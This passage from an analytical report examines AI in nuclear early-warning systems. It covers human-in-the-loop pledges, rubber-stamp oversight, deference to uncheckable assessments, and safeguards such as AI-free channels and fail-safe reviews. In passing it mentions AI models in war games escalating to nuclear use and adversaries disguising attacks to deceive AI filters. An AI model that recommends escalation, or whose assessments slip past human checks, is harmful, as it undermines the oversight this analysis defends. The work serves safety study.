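Militaries have been more careful about using AI with nuclear weapons than the January strategy might suggest. Scharre and Depp observed that militaries have been slower to adopt AI for nuclear operations than for other purposes. Saltini and Pan quote General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, calling for research into "cascading effects" and unexpected behavior when AI models feed into nuclear decisions. Cotton also favored AI for collecting and sharing data, so his caution was about how to use it.

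Caution about new systems may also fade as their track record grows. A commander might rightly refuse to defer to a new AI in its first year but find it hard to refuse after ten years without a visible error. That record would come almost entirely from harmless alerts.

Leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons could last longer because it doesn't depend on doubts about the AI. No country has used one in war since 1945, and a leader who expected retaliation would have a strong reason to wait even after a high-confidence warning. This reluctance is probably the best protection against a false alarm that everyone believes, but it protects only against a launch. A government that believed a false alarm could still disperse its bombers or send its submarines to sea, and the adversary's warning system might classify those moves as preparation for an attack.

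A president's reluctance to launch can also weaken the checks below. An officer who believes the president will never launch on a doubtful warning may pass it on, while the president assumes that officers checked it first.

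## What human judgment means when the facts come from the machine

Nuclear-armed governments have responded to concern about AI mostly by promising that people will stay in control. Several promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in a decision before anyone carries it out. It matters to an officer who receives a machine's assessment whether the promise covers that assessment or only the decision to launch.

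### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A warning assessment informs those decisions, so the commitment appears to cover it. Two years later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed a narrower principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That principle would allow a fully automated warning system.

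The table compares the main commitments. Most of the wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026.

| Text | What people must control or take part in | Does it cover the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons | Unclear |
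| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions | Yes |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defense authorization law for 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes |
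| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, but loosely |

Congress set a stricter rule for execution than the other American texts do. The law refers to "positive human actions". In ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, took this to mean that even a commander acting on delegated authority would have to be in the loop. But Congress set no matching requirement for assessments, and according to Vaddi it encouraged using AI to combine sensor data and intelligence.

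The May 2026 report repeats the American commitment without the words "all actions critical to". Taken literally, the new wording would require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president. The Trump administration may only have been shortening the sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation. The report was written for a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

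The 2022 paper by the three Western nuclear powers has the broadest wording they have all accepted, but it does not mention AI. Shanahan (2025) notes this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* and adds that the State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes furthest, demanding human control and oversight over the whole command system. Its preamble mentions automation bias and shortened response times. The resolution also has the least support from governments that have nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. No nuclear-weapon state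 voted for it, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

Even the broader texts do not specify what a person has to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorize each target, but an assessment has no target to authorize. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no agreed definition for nuclear operations. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement on keeping human control but differing views about it.

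Lin describes a chain in which AI does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. He thinks this would technically satisfy the requirement for a human in the loop, even though the leader would know only what the system supplied. The arrangement plainly satisfies the US-China wording. It less clearly satisfies the 2022 American wording, since assessing the warning is surely critical to informing the president, but a government could remove that doubt by adding one officer to read the assessment and forward it.

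Some of the people behind the American pledge never meant it to keep AI out of warning. Chris McGuire, who suggested a pledge of this kind while at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and has to be present throughout NC3. He draws the line at the decision to use the weapons. Strategic Command has moved in the same direction. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. The commander did not say whether this includes attack warning.

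### Conditions for meaningful control

Critics of these pledges often ask for "meaningful human control". Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. Philosophers have tried to define it, mostly for autonomous weapons.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for its effects.

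Neither condition requires anyone to check a particular assessment. A superhuman warning system could satisfy tracking better than today's officers do if its assessments followed the facts more closely than theirs and reflected the government's values. For example, if the government considered a false launch much worse than a missed attack, the system would have to require more evidence before reporting an attack. A system that received only simulated data, as NORAD's display did in November 1979, would fail tracking while the fault lasted, because it would report the same attack whether or not any missiles were in the air.

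The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. Even the developers would not know how often the system would miss a real attack, and the officer on duty may know even less. If anyone meets the condition, it is probably someone outside the warning center.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that a human overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A warning officer who can stop an assessment from going to the president has causal power, and Petrov used his in 1983. Self-control and good intentions are harder to count on, because the officer may be exhausted or worried about an inquiry.

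An assessment that an officer cannot check takes away access to knowledge, though perhaps not all of it. The officer cannot retrace the system's reasoning, but might know that a software test is running or that the radars show nothing. An officer with the power to override the system but no such knowledge would be guessing, and would be as likely to block a true warning as a false one. Knowledge without power is no better, because an engineer who knows about the test but has no line to the warning conference cannot prevent a false alarm.

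### When approval is only a formality

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to systems that only give advice, including nuclear early warning. They want people to be able to judge whether what the system has detected is real, weigh its recommendations and foresee the effects of acting on them. Otherwise, they write, the result is a "procedural façade of control". An officer who cannot check the system's assessment by definition does not meet the first of these requirements.

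Their main example of such a façade comes from Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that Israeli staff reviewing targets marked by an AI system called Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The staff were in the loop, but their check had almost no bearing on whether the person was a fighter. A warning officer who confirmed only that a message had come from the authorized computer would be in a similar position.

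If an officer approves every assessment an AI system produces, the president receives the same warnings as if the assessments had come straight from the system. The officer's approval may even do harm if the president mistakes it for a second opinion.

This argument holds for an officer who knows only what the system reports, but not for one who can telephone a radar site and is free to act on the answer. That officer would stop some warnings for reasons the officer understands. Human judgment can be meaningful in that sense even if the officer is less accurate than the system, as the earlier calculations showed. How meaningful it is depends on how much independent evidence the officer still has, and a government can remove all of that evidence without changing its human-in-the-loop policy.

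### Judging the system before the warning

People also exercise judgment when they test a system, choose its data and decide what its reports should trigger. They have months rather than minutes for these decisions, and others can review them. Vaddi says that since the well-known cases of officers who refused to believe false alarms, nuclear-armed states have built whole systems so that safety does not depend on one person refusing to turn a key.

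Some of these earlier decisions are moral ones. Suppose that a government considers a false launch *k* times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack. Launching then does less harm on average only if the chance of attack is above:

*k* / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 10, the chance must be above about 91 percent, and if *k* is 100, above about 99 percent. Sensor data cannot determine *k*. A president who had never considered its value would have to settle it in a few minutes, though a committee could debate it for a year.

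But a committee can only judge kinds of cases. It cannot know, for example, that the adversary's leader has just telephoned to propose a ceasefire on the night of the warning. The president may also have taken office since the committee met, and might have chosen a very different *k*. If nobody has told the president which value the system's designers assumed, the designers' judgment has replaced the president's without either side noticing.

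The testers' evidence would be weak as well. Lin lists conditions under which AI in a nuclear system is less risky, such as low stakes, time for people to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it was right. A superhuman warning system would not meet most of these conditions. It could meet the condition that people can carry on without the AI if officers kept the separate sensor feeds and stayed in practice.

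Testers also can't examine systems they don't know about. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that AI used in intelligence work or conventional operations may influence a nuclear decision without leaders knowing it was involved. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship reached commanders in a similar way. If such an error raised the estimated chance of attack, it might come from a model that no one had assessed for use in nuclear warning.

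### Self-driving cars and political decisions

The most common defense of human judgment is that people should make the decision even if the machine determines the facts. Vaddi defended human judgment against Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, who compared nuclear decisions with driving. Schneider would choose a self-driving Waymo over an average driver "10 times out of 10", even though it may make some mistakes that a person would not. He accepted that AI was not yet that good at judging what is happening in the Kremlin, but expected it to do much intelligence work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years.

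Vaddi replied that this was probably right, but that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". A war planner might tell the president that destroying certain targets would force the enemy to surrender. The president also has to consider whether the enemy's people would fight on, and what the decision would mean at home and abroad. Vaddi added that if cold analysis were enough, governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

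Driving is a poor comparison partly because presidents can agree on the facts of an attack and still disagree about how to respond. Passengers agree almost completely that a car should reach the destination without hurting anyone, so little remains to decide once the car has the facts right. If two presidents both accepted that an attack was 95 percent certain, one might launch before the warheads arrived, while the other might wait because a launch would kill millions of people and could not save the cities already under attack. Neither would have made a factual error, so a more accurate system could not show which of them was right.

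Vaddi's argument also has a weakness, because many of the considerations he calls political are predictions, such as whether the enemy will surrender. He accepts that AI might become good at analyzing them. If it did, the president would still have to decide which outcomes are worse and which risks are acceptable. That is a much smaller part of the decision than Vaddi describes, though it may be the most important. Lin would add wisdom, compassion and mercy, which he thinks only people can reliably bring to the decision for the foreseeable future.

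McGuire defends the president's role in making the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He argues that leaving this decision with a person means a "very stressful few minutes", while removing the person would add a large risk for little benefit. He also cites recent studies in which AI models playing war games resorted to nuclear weapons much more than people did. Vaddi cautioned that the results depend on what a game is designed to test. Such games concern what a system recommends, and a system that is excellent at detecting missiles could still give terrible advice about how to respond to them.

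### When the warning decides the response

Finding the facts is no longer separate from making the decision if policy ties the response to the warning. Where the law fixes the sentence for a crime, a jury that finds the defendant guilty has in effect chosen the punishment, and the judge only announces it. If a government had a rule to launch whenever the system reported an attack with high confidence, the system would be in the jury's position and the president in the judge's. Whoever wrote the rule would have made the political judgment.

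Even if no written rule requires a launch when the AI reports an attack, the president may have little practical choice. A president who hears that missiles will destroy the land-based force in ten minutes, and that an order must come within five, is formally free to wait. But if every prepared option assumes a launch and every adviser expects one, accepting the assessment comes close to deciding to launch. The president has much more freedom if the country's forces can survive the attack and respond later, because accepting the assessment then doesn't require an immediate decision.

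A factual report can contain a value judgment. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that developers have set a warning system to report "attack, high confidence" at any probability above 80 percent. The president thinks a false launch would be ten times as bad as failing to launch in a real attack, and so should launch only if the probability of an attack is at least 91 percent. If the true figure is 85 percent, the system will still report "high confidence," and the president may launch without knowing that the developers used a lower cutoff.

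Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. That would help here, because a president who heard "85 percent" could apply the 91 percent threshold and wait. But the figure would have to be well calibrated, and nobody could establish that for real attacks. The president would also need to have thought about the threshold before that night.

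### Whether an expert's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Deferring about the facts raises an older dispute over what it means to accept an authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people should accept an authority if they will then act on the reasons that apply to them better than they would by weighing those reasons themselves. The authority's directive then replaces some of those reasons instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief. She argued that if people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons for and against. Both wrote about human authorities, so applying their views to a machine extends them.

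The invented table of 1,000 alerts shows why replacing the officer's judgment with the system's can be attractive. An officer who follows the system only when the two agree always ends up with their own answer, so the system adds nothing and the officer is right 929 times. An officer who always defers to the system is right 987 times. Replacement also prevents the officer from double-counting evidence that both they and the system used.

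In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) rejects the view that an authority's verdict should replace all of a person's own reasons, because the person could not then notice when the authority had gone badly wrong. She prefers to treat experts as advisers and weigh their views along with other evidence. In the table, the system correctly judged only two of the ten alerts caused by exercise data, while the officer correctly judged nine. If the officer used their own judgment for those ten alerts and deferred to the system on the rest, the total number of correct judgments would rise to 994.

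That total assumes the officer can recognize the ten cases. A defender of replacement could say that the officer may keep any reasons for thinking the system is faulty tonight, and should set aside only reasons about whether an attack is likely. On this view, an officer should ignore the feeling that an attack makes no sense in a quiet week, because the system already accounts for the political situation. But the officer should act on a call from an engineer who says a simulation is running on the live computers.

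Some evidence bears both on whether an attack is under way and on whether the system is working. If the system reports a raid but the radars show nothing, the officer has reason to doubt the attack and to suspect a fault in the system. Under replacement, the officer would have to disregard this mismatch when judging the attack but use it when judging the system. In November 1979, officers correctly treated the same kind of mismatch as decisive.

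Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones offers a partial answer. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. Raz left open whether people should disobey an authority that is clearly wrong, but pointed out that they could do so without redoing its work. The false alarm of June 1980 was clearly wrong in this sense because the missile counts on the screens followed no logical pattern, but the simulated attack of 1979 contained no such sign.

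Lackey's view has its own difficulty when the expert is a superhuman system. People use an adviser's reasons to decide how much weight to give the advice, but the officer cannot follow this system's reasons. An officer who treats the system as an adviser can therefore judge its advice only by its stated confidence, its record and any evidence from other sources. This works if the officer weighs them well, but the experiments on human and AI decisions suggest that people usually don't.

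Both sides could also accept limiting a system's authority to particular subjects. An officer has good grounds to let a system's impact prediction replace their own estimate, because thousands of tests support it. The officer has no comparable grounds for treating the system as an authority on whether a foreign leader intends to attack. Lackey's model fits that claim better, even if the system turns out to be the best judge available, since nobody could yet know that it was.

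### Who is responsible for a wrong assessment

People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have known what would happen. When officers cannot check an assessment, everyone near the decision has less control over the outcome and is less able to foresee it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can do things for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because neither their makers nor their users could predict them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to prevent such gaps by ensuring that some person can answer for the system.

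The opposite danger is that blame falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A warning officer whose approval was a formality would fit the description, because the officer's name would be on an assessment that they could not have known was wrong.

A fairer division would hold people responsible for what they could have done differently.

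| Person | What they controlled | What they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer on duty | Whether to make the available checks | Ignoring a silent radar or skipping a required call |
| Developers and testers | The data, the tests and the reported limits | Hiding known faults or overstating what the tests showed |
| Commanders who wrote the orders | What an assessment may trigger | Letting it replace confirmation by a second sensor |
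| President | The response, and the policy behind it | Launching, or keeping a policy that left no time to check |

The president bears the most responsibility, even without being able to check the warning, because presidents also choose the policy and have years to learn that the assessment would be uncheckable. Russia regards the human decision-maker as responsible for any decision to use force, and a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility". These statements identify who must answer for a launch but do not make that person any better able to avoid a mistaken one.

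International law does not settle whether a state acts unlawfully if it launches nuclear weapons on a false warning. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but left open the extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival is at stake. Amoroso and colleagues ask what follows if a government honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers have debated whether such a mistake can excuse the use of force, but mostly about cyberattacks and hardly at all about nuclear warning. If the law excused only reasonable mistakes, a government that had deployed a system it knew it could not check would find it harder to claim that excuse.

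## Rules and force postures that reduce dependence on the assessment

A government that expects to receive assessments its officers cannot check can change the warning center's rules so that officers contribute more evidence of their own. It can also arrange its forces so that a wrong assessment does less harm.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the system's

One possible rule would have officers look at the radar and satellite feeds and record how likely they think an attack is before they see the system's assessment. The commander would then receive both figures. This rule is an illustration based on the research on advice, not an existing proposal for nuclear warning.

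Having officers judge before they see the system's report would protect the independence that makes a second opinion useful. In the earlier example, a confirmation from an officer judging alone multiplied the odds of attack by 9. Suppose the same officer sees the system's report first and confirms 90 percent of real attacks, as before, but also 80 percent of the system's false alarms. A confirmation then multiplies the odds by only 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, although the commander hears the same confirmation in both cases.

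Written records could also protect officers from each other's influence. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which analysts, former military advisers and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. The outcome often depended more on who spoke confidently than on the data. A junior officer who has already recorded a 5 percent chance of attack will find it harder to move toward a general's opinion without saying so.

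A rule that held back the system's assessment for 60 seconds would take up one minute of a seven-minute conference. That delay may be acceptable for a missile with a 30-minute flight, but not for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

The rule also fails if officers have to record a judgment only when the system has detected an attack, because they can then infer the system's answer from the request. They would have to record judgments for ordinary detections too, which would be manageable at the 1979 rate of about four routine conferences a day.

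Officers may also stick to their recorded judgments. Participants in the workshop trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it didn't. An officer who had recorded "no attack" might likewise reject a correct warning. The commander could limit the effect of this bias by combining the two original figures without asking the officer for a revised one.

### A warning channel without AI

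Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes that leaders should always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems should still work if the AI fails. A government could go further and keep one warning channel free of AI from the sensor to the officer's screen. For example, the northern radars could report through conventional software and their own telephone lines, while an AI system combined all the other data.

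An error in the AI or its training data could not then reach the second channel, and the crews who ran it would stay in practice. But the channel would need its own sensors as well as its own software. Suppose the AI raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless alerts and the other channel on 5 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.05 percent of harmless alerts. Now suppose that one in ten of the AI's false alarms comes from a faulty sensor that feeds both channels and misleads both. The joint rate becomes:

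0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 1% × 5% = 0.145%

That is nearly three times as high. Higgins also suggests running several AI systems trained on different data, which would be cheaper than a separate channel. This approach would help against bad training data, but all the systems could still be wrong if they read the same faulty sensor.

An older, separate channel requires extra equipment and crews, and it will often disagree with the AI. If their errors were unrelated, the two would disagree on about 59 of every 1,000 harmless alerts, and the AI would be right in about 50 of those. Officers might reasonably conclude that the older channel is usually wrong and start ignoring it. They would then also ignore it in the other nine or ten cases, when it is right and the AI reports an attack that does not exist.

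AI could also enter the channel without anyone in the warning center noticing. Filters that discard false missile tracks, like the one Agahi describes, could process the data before it reaches a screen that officers believe shows the original readings. Engineers would have to list every program between the sensor and the screen and review the list after each upgrade.

### A system that can cancel alarms but not raise them

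A government worried about AI false alarms might allow the system only to cancel alarms, while sensors and officers raise them as they do now. This rule is also an illustration, although the track filters under development do something similar at an earlier stage.

The rule prevents a malfunctioning AI from starting a crisis when no sensor has detected anything. But once there is an alarm, officers will notice whether the system cancels it, and if it doesn't, that becomes evidence of an attack.

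Suppose the system cancels 99 percent of false alarms and 1 percent of real attacks. It is then silent in 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms, so its silence multiplies the odds of attack by:

0.99 / 0.01 = 99

If one alert in 1,000 comes from a real attack, an alarm that the system does not cancel has a 9 percent chance of being real. The chance was the same with the earlier system, which reported attacks openly, because once an alarm has been raised, the rule changes only the wording on the screen. In a grave crisis, when one alert in ten might be real, the system's failure to cancel an alarm would raise the chance that it is real from 10 to 92 percent.

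The problem gets worse as the system improves. The table assumes that the system always cancels the alerts for 1 percent of real attacks and that one alert in 1,000 is real.

| False alarms cancelled | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 99% | 99 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 50% |

Ordering officers to ignore the system's silence about an alarm would probably not work, since they would still know which alarms it had not cancelled. Developers could make silence weaker evidence of an attack by having the system withhold half its cancellations at random. Silence would then only double the odds of an attack, but officers would have to deal with about half of the false alarms themselves.

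Silence can also mean that the system has crashed. If it fails to respond to 5 percent of alerts, whatever their cause, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17, which brings the probability to 1.6 percent. An officer who did not know about the crashes would still estimate 9 percent. The system could send a separate message confirming that it had examined an alarm and not cancelled it, but that message would effectively be another alarm.

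The rule also causes more attacks to be missed. The system would cancel ten of every 1,000 warnings of real attacks, and an adversary who learned what the system classifies as a false alarm could try to make an attack look like one.

### Planting false assessments in exercises

A very accurate system makes few errors, so an exercise team could insert false assessments among true ones and count how many the officers reject. This exercise is also hypothetical, though Pogrebna and Paul's workshop was similar in some ways. Each group went through the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also had an AI that pointed out where bias might enter before the group deliberated.

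The workshop was designed to explore how groups behave, not to measure how often people catch a wrong assessment. Because the rounds always came in the same order, practice could also explain any improvement in the last round. A test for warning officers would have to vary the order.

A test of how well officers catch planted errors would also need many cases. If officers caught 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. If they caught 75 of 100, the range would narrow to between 65 and 83 percent. The team running the test would have to include correct warnings of attack, or officers could get a perfect score by rejecting every warning. It should also report separate results for errors that a radar showing no missiles would expose and errors that matched what every screen showed, because an average could hide a complete failure on the second kind.

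Officers who know that an exercise contains planted errors will look for them, so they may catch more than they would on an ordinary shift. More exercises would not fully solve this. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

Exercises can cause the accident they are meant to prevent. Planted assessments would have to run on separate equipment to avoid a repeat of November 1979. Crews who saw many simulated attacks and no real ones might also mistake a real warning for a drill.

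Presidents also need to practice making launch-on-warning decisions. The only exercise ever held to train a president for one may have been in October 1977, according to *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024).

### Fail-safe reviews

Rules for a warning center cover only the AI that its commanders know about. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, wants nuclear-armed states to search more widely through "fail-safe reviews", which are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems. The reviews are meant to reduce the chance that someone uses a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority.

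The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for reviews that cover AI across the whole nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. It also warns that some assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold, for example that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

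Reviewers might trace one exercise warning back from the president's briefing to the original sensors and reports, noting every program that changed it. They could have found the chatbot behind the mistaken report about the Chinese ship this way.

Traditional fail-safe measures would not be enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives as examples coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches, and the rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon. These protect mainly against accidents and unauthorized launches, and would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false assessment, the danger von Hippel emphasizes. A review of warning AI would therefore have to examine the evidence that reaches the president as well as the locks on the weapons.

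The United States is the main example of a government that has carried out such a review. Congress required the review in 2022, and the reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have since held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

In February 2026, five organizations called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, including those against false warning. Former senior military officers from the United States, India and Pakistan signed the organizations' statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). It points out that a state can do this without negotiation, a treaty or verification. This is a major advantage while relations are bad, because a government benefits from finding faults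 in its own safeguards whatever its rivals do.

But a review describes a system only as it was when reviewed. The American review took about two years from the law to the final briefing, and developers could replace an AI model several times in that period. Reviewers with the right knowledge may also be scarce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

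### International safeguards for the assessment stage

States could also agree on safeguards. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers against AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and for independent auditors to check whether they follow best practices.

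In a July 2026 speech published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball said more specifically that AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that authorize a launch. This would stop a computer from turning its own false alarm into a launch, but an officer could still relay the false alarm to the president by telephone.

An agreement on assessments would therefore have to cover what leaders may rely on. For example, states could promise to keep two kinds of sensor, or to tell leaders which parts of a briefing came from AI. Kimball's proposal for regular reports to an expert international body would give states a place to discuss such terms. The reports would have to leave out some details, because an adversary who knew how a system recognizes false alarms could deceive it more easily.

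Perry World House considers agreements on AI and nuclear weapons more promising than many other kinds of arms control. It accepts that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, but argues that the pace of military adoption matters more than the pace of AI research. Militaries adopt AI slowly enough, in its view, for an agreement to remain useful for years. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programs.

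This argument is stronger for testing standards than for how a warning center is set up, because a foreign inspector could not easily confirm that a classified channel contained no AI. Still, a state that secretly broke a promise to keep AI out of the channel would gain little except speed, and would increase its own risk of starting a war by mistake.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. During a warning, a caller could explain something that no sensor can detect, such as that a launch was an accident, but the caller could also be lying.

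Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As Bessent described it, the understanding covers decisions and major operations but does not mention the assessments behind them. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

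### Waiting for detonations

A government can avoid much of the problem if it does not have to act on a warning. If enough of its forces and command links can survive an attack, its leaders can wait until warheads explode, which they can confirm without a superhuman AI.

The better protected a country's nuclear forces are, the surer its president should be of an attack before launching. By the earlier formula, if a false launch is twice as bad as failing to launch in a real attack, launching makes sense when the probability of a real attack is above 67 percent. If protection reduces the harm from failing to launch to a hundredth of what it was, a false launch becomes 200 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 99.5 percent, a level of confidence that few warnings could justify.

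Critics of launch on warning argue that the United States already has no need to launch before incoming warheads land. Von Hippel writes that the posture leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide, under pressure from a Strategic Command that might be convinced the attack is real. He argues that if about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea do not deter an attack, being ready to launch land-based missiles quickly will not either. He thinks the posture survives because Strategic Command has assigned a target to every missile warhead and puts covering those targets ahead of avoiding a mistaken launch. Because decades of attempts to change this have failed, he would get rid of the land-based missiles.

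In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton also thinks enough of the American arsenal would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage to any adversary under any plausible circumstances. He recommends that the United States stop targeting other countries' nuclear forces, because targeting them pressures those countries to use their weapons before they lose them. If his advice worked, Russian and Chinese leaders would also have less reason to act on a warning they could not check.

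*Launch Under Attack* (Kemp and Montoya, 2023) recommended ending the option to launch land-based missiles before they are hit. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, who disagree, summarize its findings in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. In simulated Russian attacks, at least 100 and possibly 200 of the 400 missiles survived. Each carries one warhead. If 100 survived, then adding von Hippel's figure of 1,000 warheads at sea and leaving bombers aside, the United States would have 1,100 warheads after waiting, compared with 1,400 if it launched every land-based missile in time. Launching on warning would therefore preserve about a fifth of the force.

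Lowther and Williams reply that the option to launch on warning is meant mainly to deter an attack and only secondarily to save missiles. A Russian leader cannot know whether the warheads would hit full silos or empty ones. Lowther and Williams also object to calling the American position a launch-on-warning posture or doctrine, since the president may launch on warning but is not obliged to.

Their most specific argument is that if crews cannot launch missiles quickly, an attacker could fire one wave, see by satellite which silos survived, and fire again only at those. Suppose each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. Sending two warheads at once to each of 450 silos takes 900 warheads and leaves about 18 silos intact. Sending one to each silo, then one to each of the 90 survivors, gives the same result with only 540 warheads, which might make an attack more tempting.

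But the first wave would also confirm the attack. If the surviving missiles were still ready, the president could launch them before the second wave arrived. The argument therefore counts against making missiles slow to launch, but much less against keeping them ready and waiting for detonations. An attacker could not be sure that the president would wait, so some of the deterrent would remain. But a president could also abandon the policy under pressure during a false alarm, so it would reassure critics less than disabling the option to launch on warning.

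Lowther and Williams also doubt that the other forces would survive. Conventional missiles could destroy submarines in port, bombers not on nuclear alert, radars and command posts, and new technology may make submarines at sea easier to find. The threat to submarines in port does not reduce the number of warheads already at sea. The threat to command posts is harder to answer, because surviving missiles are of little use if nobody with authority can order their launch. A government that planned to wait would therefore have to protect its leaders and communications, or delegate launch authority in advance. Delegation would create its own risk of an unauthorized or mistaken launch.

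Lowther and Williams note that other layers of the system caught every past false alarm. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. This record is evidence that the checks worked, but an AI that processed data for several layers could make them all miss the same error.

Both sides want forces that can survive a first strike, so that leaders need not decide on incomplete information. Lowther and Williams would build mobile missiles and more deeply buried facilities, and disperse bombers on nuclear alert. They want to keep the launch option because they do not think current modernization plans will produce such a force.

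A government that waited for detonations before retaliating would still use warning assessments to decide whether to move leaders or disperse bombers, so a false warning could alarm an adversary. But the government would have time to discover the mistake and call the bombers back.

### What governments have adopted

The table compares the seven arrangements. "None known" means no government is publicly known to have adopted the arrangement as a rule for AI warning assessments.

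| Arrangement | Improves checking | Preserves independence | Removes the need to check | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers record a judgment first | Somewhat | Yes, if the data are independent | No | None known |
| One channel without AI | Yes | Yes, if it has its own sensors | No | None known |
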